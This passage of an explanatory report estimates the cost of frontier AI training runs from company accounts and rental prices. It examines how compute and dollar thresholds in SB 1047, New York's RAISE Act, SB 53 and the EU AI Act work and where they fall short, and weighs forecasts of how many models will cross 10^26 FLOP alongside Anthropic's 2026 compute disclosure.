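Later evidence comes from company accounts. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared OpenAI with MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese AI companies that had to publish detailed accounts when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. They estimated the cost of final training runs from rental prices and compared it with each company's total spending on computing for research and development (R&D). They matched each period of spending with the models released one quarter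 later, because companies pay for this work months before a release.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

OpenAI's total is uncertain because Epoch AI took it from press reports about documents that investors saw in September 2024, when spending for the last quarter was still a projection. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years and counted $2 billion for research. If the cost was spread over three years, the total would be $6 billion and the share for final runs about 8%.

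Most of OpenAI's spending on final training runs went to GPT-4.5. Epoch assumed that this run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. Using the geometric mean of each range, the run cost about $390 million.

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which accounts for about 40% of the final-run total and could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, Denain and Wu get a share of about 12%, which is too low because total spending still includes those models' research costs. Epoch AI puts MiniMax's R&D compute spending at $142 million for the first nine months of 2025. If that is right, the twelve-month total should be higher and the share lower than 22.6%.

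The 2024 paper's range of 1.2 to 4 for the ratio of total cost to final-run cost covers only the work that went into one model. It can therefore hold even if final runs take 10% of a company's R&D spending, which would make the total ten times their cost. The R&D budget also pays for basic research, models the company never releases and early experiments for models that are years away. A developer could spend $400 million on a final run and another $400 million on experiments for that model, giving a ratio of 2, while spending billions on other projects.

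The different denominators probably don't explain the whole gap. Revenue from released models eventually has to cover general research and failures too, and including a share of those costs would push the ratio for each model well above 2. The paper's range also relies mainly on projects from 2020 to 2022, so it may be too low for recent models. On the other hand, Denain and Wu measured dollars rather than FLOP. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of compute than of spending.

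The staff share of costs is somewhat lower in company accounts than the paper's 29–49%. In Epoch AI's figures, staff account for about 25% of the combined cost of staff and R&D compute at MiniMax, and 28% at Z.ai. Anthropic's figures for 2025 don't separate staff from other expenses, but even if all of the remaining $2.9 billion went to staff, the share would be about 41%. These figures cover whole companies and can include staff who do no research.

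## 2024 to 2026: cost estimates in laws and forecasts

Several governments want stricter rules for the most powerful AI models and need a way to identify those models before anyone has tested them. Most have used a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which the developer has extra duties. Some lawmakers also added a dollar threshold, so a model's legal status could depend on how the developer calculated the cost of the training run.

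### What 10²⁶ FLOP costs

The usual thresholds are 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of about 989 trillion FLOP a second with 16-bit numbers, so at 40% utilization it gets through about 1.42 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour:

10²⁶ FLOP ÷ (1.42 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per hour) ≈ 70 million chip-hours

At $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP about $14 million. The larger run would cost about $187 million at 30% utilization and about $112 million at 50%.

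The number format can affect the cost more than utilization does. The H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a developer that trained entirely in 8-bit could reach 10²⁶ FLOP for about $70 million. The thresholds are set in total operations, regardless of precision.

A fixed threshold also gets cheaper to reach every year. On A100 chips, 10²⁶ FLOP would have taken about 223 million chip-hours, or $380 million at the rental price used for BLOOM. Epoch AI has estimated that chip performance per dollar improves by 1.35× a year. At that rate, today's cost of $140 million would fall to about $77 million in two years.

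### From cost tests to revenue tests

California's legislature passed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The bill covered a new model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices, so in effect it prescribed the rental-price method.

At $2 an hour, a run just above 10²⁶ FLOP costs $140 million and meets both conditions. If an amortized estimate of the same run is half as large, the cost is $70 million, which is below the $100 million threshold. The amortized cost would pass that threshold only above 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so a run between those two sizes would be covered only if its cost were calculated at the hourly rate.

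The bill specified cloud prices, so developers that own their chips could not use their lower internal costs. This would have mattered most for Google. Gemini Ultra's estimated cost was above the limit at rental prices ($191 million) but below it by the amortized method ($30 million). The model would have been exempt either way because its training used roughly 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The bill left the calculation to the developer's reasonable assessment, and even "average cloud prices" allowed some choice. A run that cost $200 million at Google Cloud's standard rate would have cost $90 million with its 55% discount for a three-year commitment. Choosing between two rental prices could therefore change the estimate as much as choosing between the rental and amortized methods.

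New York's legislature used the same two numbers in the RAISE Act, which it passed in June 2025. That version also covered some cheaper models made by distillation, or training a model to imitate a stronger one. Its duties applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models. Amendments agreed to at the governor's signing replaced this spending test with a revenue test.

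| Law | Compute test | Money test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Over 10²⁶ | Run costs over $100M at average cloud prices | Vetoed in 2024 |
| RAISE Act, New York, as first passed | Over 10²⁶ | Run costs over $100M, and developer's total spending over $100M | Amended before taking effect |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Over 10²⁶ | Developer's annual revenue over $500M | Takes effect January 2027 |
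| SB 53, California | Over 10²⁶ | Annual revenue over $500M for the strictest duties | In force since January 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ | None | Duties began in August 2025 |

Revenue is much easier to check than the cost of a training run, because it appears in a company's accounts and doesn't require choosing a chip price or guessing the utilization. But it is a poor measure of what a company can afford to train. A new lab with billions of dollars from investors and no customers would have met SB 1047's cost threshold, yet it would escape SB 53's strictest duties until it had enough revenue.

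The EU's AI Act uses compute alone, presuming that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, though the developer can contest this. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Reaching the threshold costs about $14 million on H100s, which many companies can afford even if they could not spend enough to be covered by a $100 million cost test.

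### Compute as a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) call training compute an imperfect proxy for risk but argue that it is the best available way to decide which models regulators should examine. More compute generally produces a more capable model, which can do more harm if someone misuses it or it fails. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, and a cloud company can check the figure without learning how the model works. Cutting compute to stay under a regulatory threshold usually makes the model weaker, which also lowers the risk.

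Compute also tracks cost, so a compute threshold can exempt small developers without a dollar test. As chips improve, the same amount of compute costs less and smaller developers can reach the threshold, which Heim and Koessler see as one reason to raise thresholds over time. Better algorithms are a reason to lower them, because developers need less compute to reach the same capability. Epoch AI estimates algorithmic progress at about 3× a year, with a range of 2× to 6×. At 3×, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP now will take 10²⁵ in about two years.

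For these reasons, Heim and Koessler want a threshold to trigger notification and testing. The safeguards a developer needs would depend on the test results. If the threshold is somewhat too low, the developer of a harmless model has to do some paperwork and evaluations. A dangerous model that never reaches the threshold is a bigger problem.

### What the thresholds miss

Writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that this was becoming more likely. When the EU drafted its law, 90–99% of training compute went into pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Developers have since relied more on other methods, and the usual compute count gives some of those too little weight and leaves others out.

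Reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem before answering, is included in the compute count but adds far more capability per FLOP than pre-training. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. The extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, although the article's authors were guessing at both that figure and whether o1 was built on GPT-4o. Because o1 also uses more compute on each answer, training doesn't explain the whole gain.

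Distillation can hide much more, because most rules count only the new model's training and ignore the compute that went into its teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, took 3% of the compute used to train the original BERT model and kept 97% of its capabilities. A developer could train a large model, keep it private and sell a distilled version that stays below the threshold. New York's original distillation clause dealt with part of this problem but had its own cost test.

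Synthetic data, text that other models generate for training, raises a similar problem. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating it took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training. The EU counts this compute, but President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, no longer in force, did not. Neither approach clearly covers reward models, which grade another model's answers during training.

Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argued that later training usually added about 1% to the compute, and at most about 14% in typical cases, and that downstream developers repeat it too often to keep measuring it. The first reason is now much weaker. The 2025 article puts the figure at about one-fifth for DeepSeek's R1-Zero and reports that reasoning-training compute was growing tenfold every three to five months. That pace can't last once reasoning training makes up much of the total, but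 a rule that ignored reasoning training would now miss a lot of compute. SB 53 counts later training by the developer as well as the original run.

Cost estimates can be too low if they count only pre-training. The formula of six FLOP per parameter per token covers pre-training, so an estimator who uses only that formula leaves out the cost of reasoning training. An estimate for the final run may also leave out the cost of generating a teacher model's answers or synthetic data.

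Despite these problems, Epoch AI's and Google DeepMind's writers did not want to abandon thresholds. They suggested better ways of counting, more testing, and rules for whole organisations or particular uses of AI. Such rules would affect Google DeepMind, but the examples are valid regardless. Revenue tests already move the law towards regulating whole organisations, because they consider a developer's size as well as the size of one model.

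### How spending becomes a forecast

Regulators also need to know how many models a threshold will catch in a few years. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts from the money that developers put into hardware:

compute of the largest run = investment in the cluster × chip performance per dollar × length of the run

The investment is the cluster's acquisition cost, because the number of chips a developer buys determines how fast it can train. For example, at the $30,600 per chip used in the BLOOM reconstruction, an $800 million cluster of A100s would have about 26,000 chips. At 40% of their peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP a second, they would perform about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days.

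To forecast the whole field, Epoch projects the largest run for each year and assumes that other models will be spread out below it much as they were from 2010 to 2024. It adjusts that pattern for the number of models expected near the top, then draws random models from it and counts those above each threshold. It ran three scenarios:

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
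| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models in 2030 with over a tenth of the largest run's compute | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Total above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

Investment in the aggressive scenario is 33 times that in the conservative one, and the other two inputs also raise the count, but the count for 2030 is less than nine times as high. Once the largest runs are far above 10²⁶ FLOP, making them larger adds few models to the count. An error in the cost of the largest cluster therefore affects this forecast less than it would affect a forecast of the size of the largest run.

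The inputs depend partly on judgment. Epoch compared its scenarios with the forecasts of 13 staff members, and cut the investment figures after finding that the median and aggressive scenarios implied unreasonable power demand in 2030. The count covers only notable models that needed a new training run, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 count as one model because DeepSeek built R1 by training V3 further.

Epoch AI found that training time for frontier language models had grown about 1.4× a year since 2020, but argued that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer that starts later with better chips and algorithms can overtake a run already under way. If that trend continued, runs would reach the nine-month limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. After that, developers could keep compute growing at the same rate only by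 using more chips, so acquisition costs would have to rise faster.

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) start from the total compute available for AI rather than from dollar costs. They had two estimates of its annual growth, 3.4× from one source and 6.3× from the historical record for training. They gave the lower estimate three times as much weight and got 4.1×. They assigned 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in 2027 and 2028, then divided that share among large and small models according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023.

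By the end of 2028, they expect 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP (90% interval: 103 to 306) and 81 above 10²⁶ (45 to 148). If Epoch's median count grows steadily between 2027 and 2030, it reaches about 120 by the same date, which is within that interval. This agreement is limited evidence for either forecast, because both use Epoch's database of notable models and would share any errors in its compute estimates.

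Both forecasts imply that regulators with a fixed threshold will have many more models to examine each year. Kumar and Manning also tried a moving threshold, set at a tenth of the largest run so far. It would cover a median of only 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028. But to tell whether the rules applied to them, developers would need to know the size of the largest run, which a competitor often keeps secret.

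### Anthropic's disclosure

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed on 4 December that most Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Kaplan added that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high. According to a forum post by backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic clarified that the figure includes post-training, so reasoning training doesn't explain the difference from public estimates.

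"Most" allows for exceptions, and in a reply to backslashN, the user Vladimir_Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still be above 10²⁶ FLOP. If one is, SB 53 still applies to Anthropic as a developer. But a duty tied to each new frontier model, such as publishing a report at release, wouldn't apply to a Claude model below that threshold, however capable it was. The EU's threshold would cover any of these models above 10²⁵ FLOP.

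Training compute also seems to be a weaker guide to capability than it used to be. Pre-training loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and it normally falls as developers use more compute. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The tests were not run identically, but the pattern fits the argument that reasoning training can add capability without much more pre-training.

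A lower threshold would catch more of these models. In October 2026 the technology investor David Sacks criticised a draft bill in Congress that he attributed to Anthropic. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the draft classifies models above 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier systems. Sacks argued that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. The cost conversion partly supports his objection, since a well-funded startup can afford a $14 million run, and such runs will get cheaper. A revenue test like California's could exempt most startups without raising the compute threshold.

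Anthropic's compute figures also look small relative to its spending. At $140 million, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 1.4% of the nearly $10 billion Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch's forecast assumes that larger hardware investments lead to larger training runs. If developers use new clusters mainly for experiments and serving customers, the forecast will overestimate the size of the runs.

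### What happens when a compute estimate is too high

If an estimator calculates chip-hours from compute, doubling the compute estimate doubles the cost estimate under either method. An error in the compute estimate has no effect if the developer has reported its chip-hours. The error can also partly cancel out when the number format is uncertain. Vladimir_Nesov had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 8-bit, and switched to a smaller run in 16-bit after the disclosure. At 40% utilization and $2 per chip-hour, the 8-bit run would cost about $210 million and a 16-bit run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost $140 million, so cutting the compute by two-thirds cuts the cost by only one-third.

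The error changes the count of models above 10²⁶ FLOP only when it moves a model across that threshold. If the true figure is half the estimate, a model estimated at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP stays in the count, but one estimated at 1.5 × 10²⁶ drops out. Many recent models are close enough to the threshold for this to matter. A developer's legal duties depend on the compute it actually used, so the error doesn't change them, but it can mislead a regulator about how many models to expect.

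If every estimate in Epoch's data were twice the true figure, the field would reach each compute threshold about five months later than projected, given Epoch's assumption that compute grows 4.6× a year. Epoch's median forecast has about 10 models above 10²⁶ FLOP at the start of 2026 and 30 a year later. A five-month delay would reduce the 30 to about 18.

An error that has grown over time would distort the forecast more than a constant one. If the estimates were right in 2023 but twice the true figure by 2026, compute actually grew by about 3.7× a year instead of 4.6×, and the forecast would become less accurate every year. Anthropic's disclosure makes this kind of error plausible. As developers publish less, estimators have had to rely more on benchmark scores, and that method overestimates the compute of a lab with unusually efficient training. But the disclosure covers only one developer,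 and without exact figures for its models, estimators can't calculate a correction for the rest.
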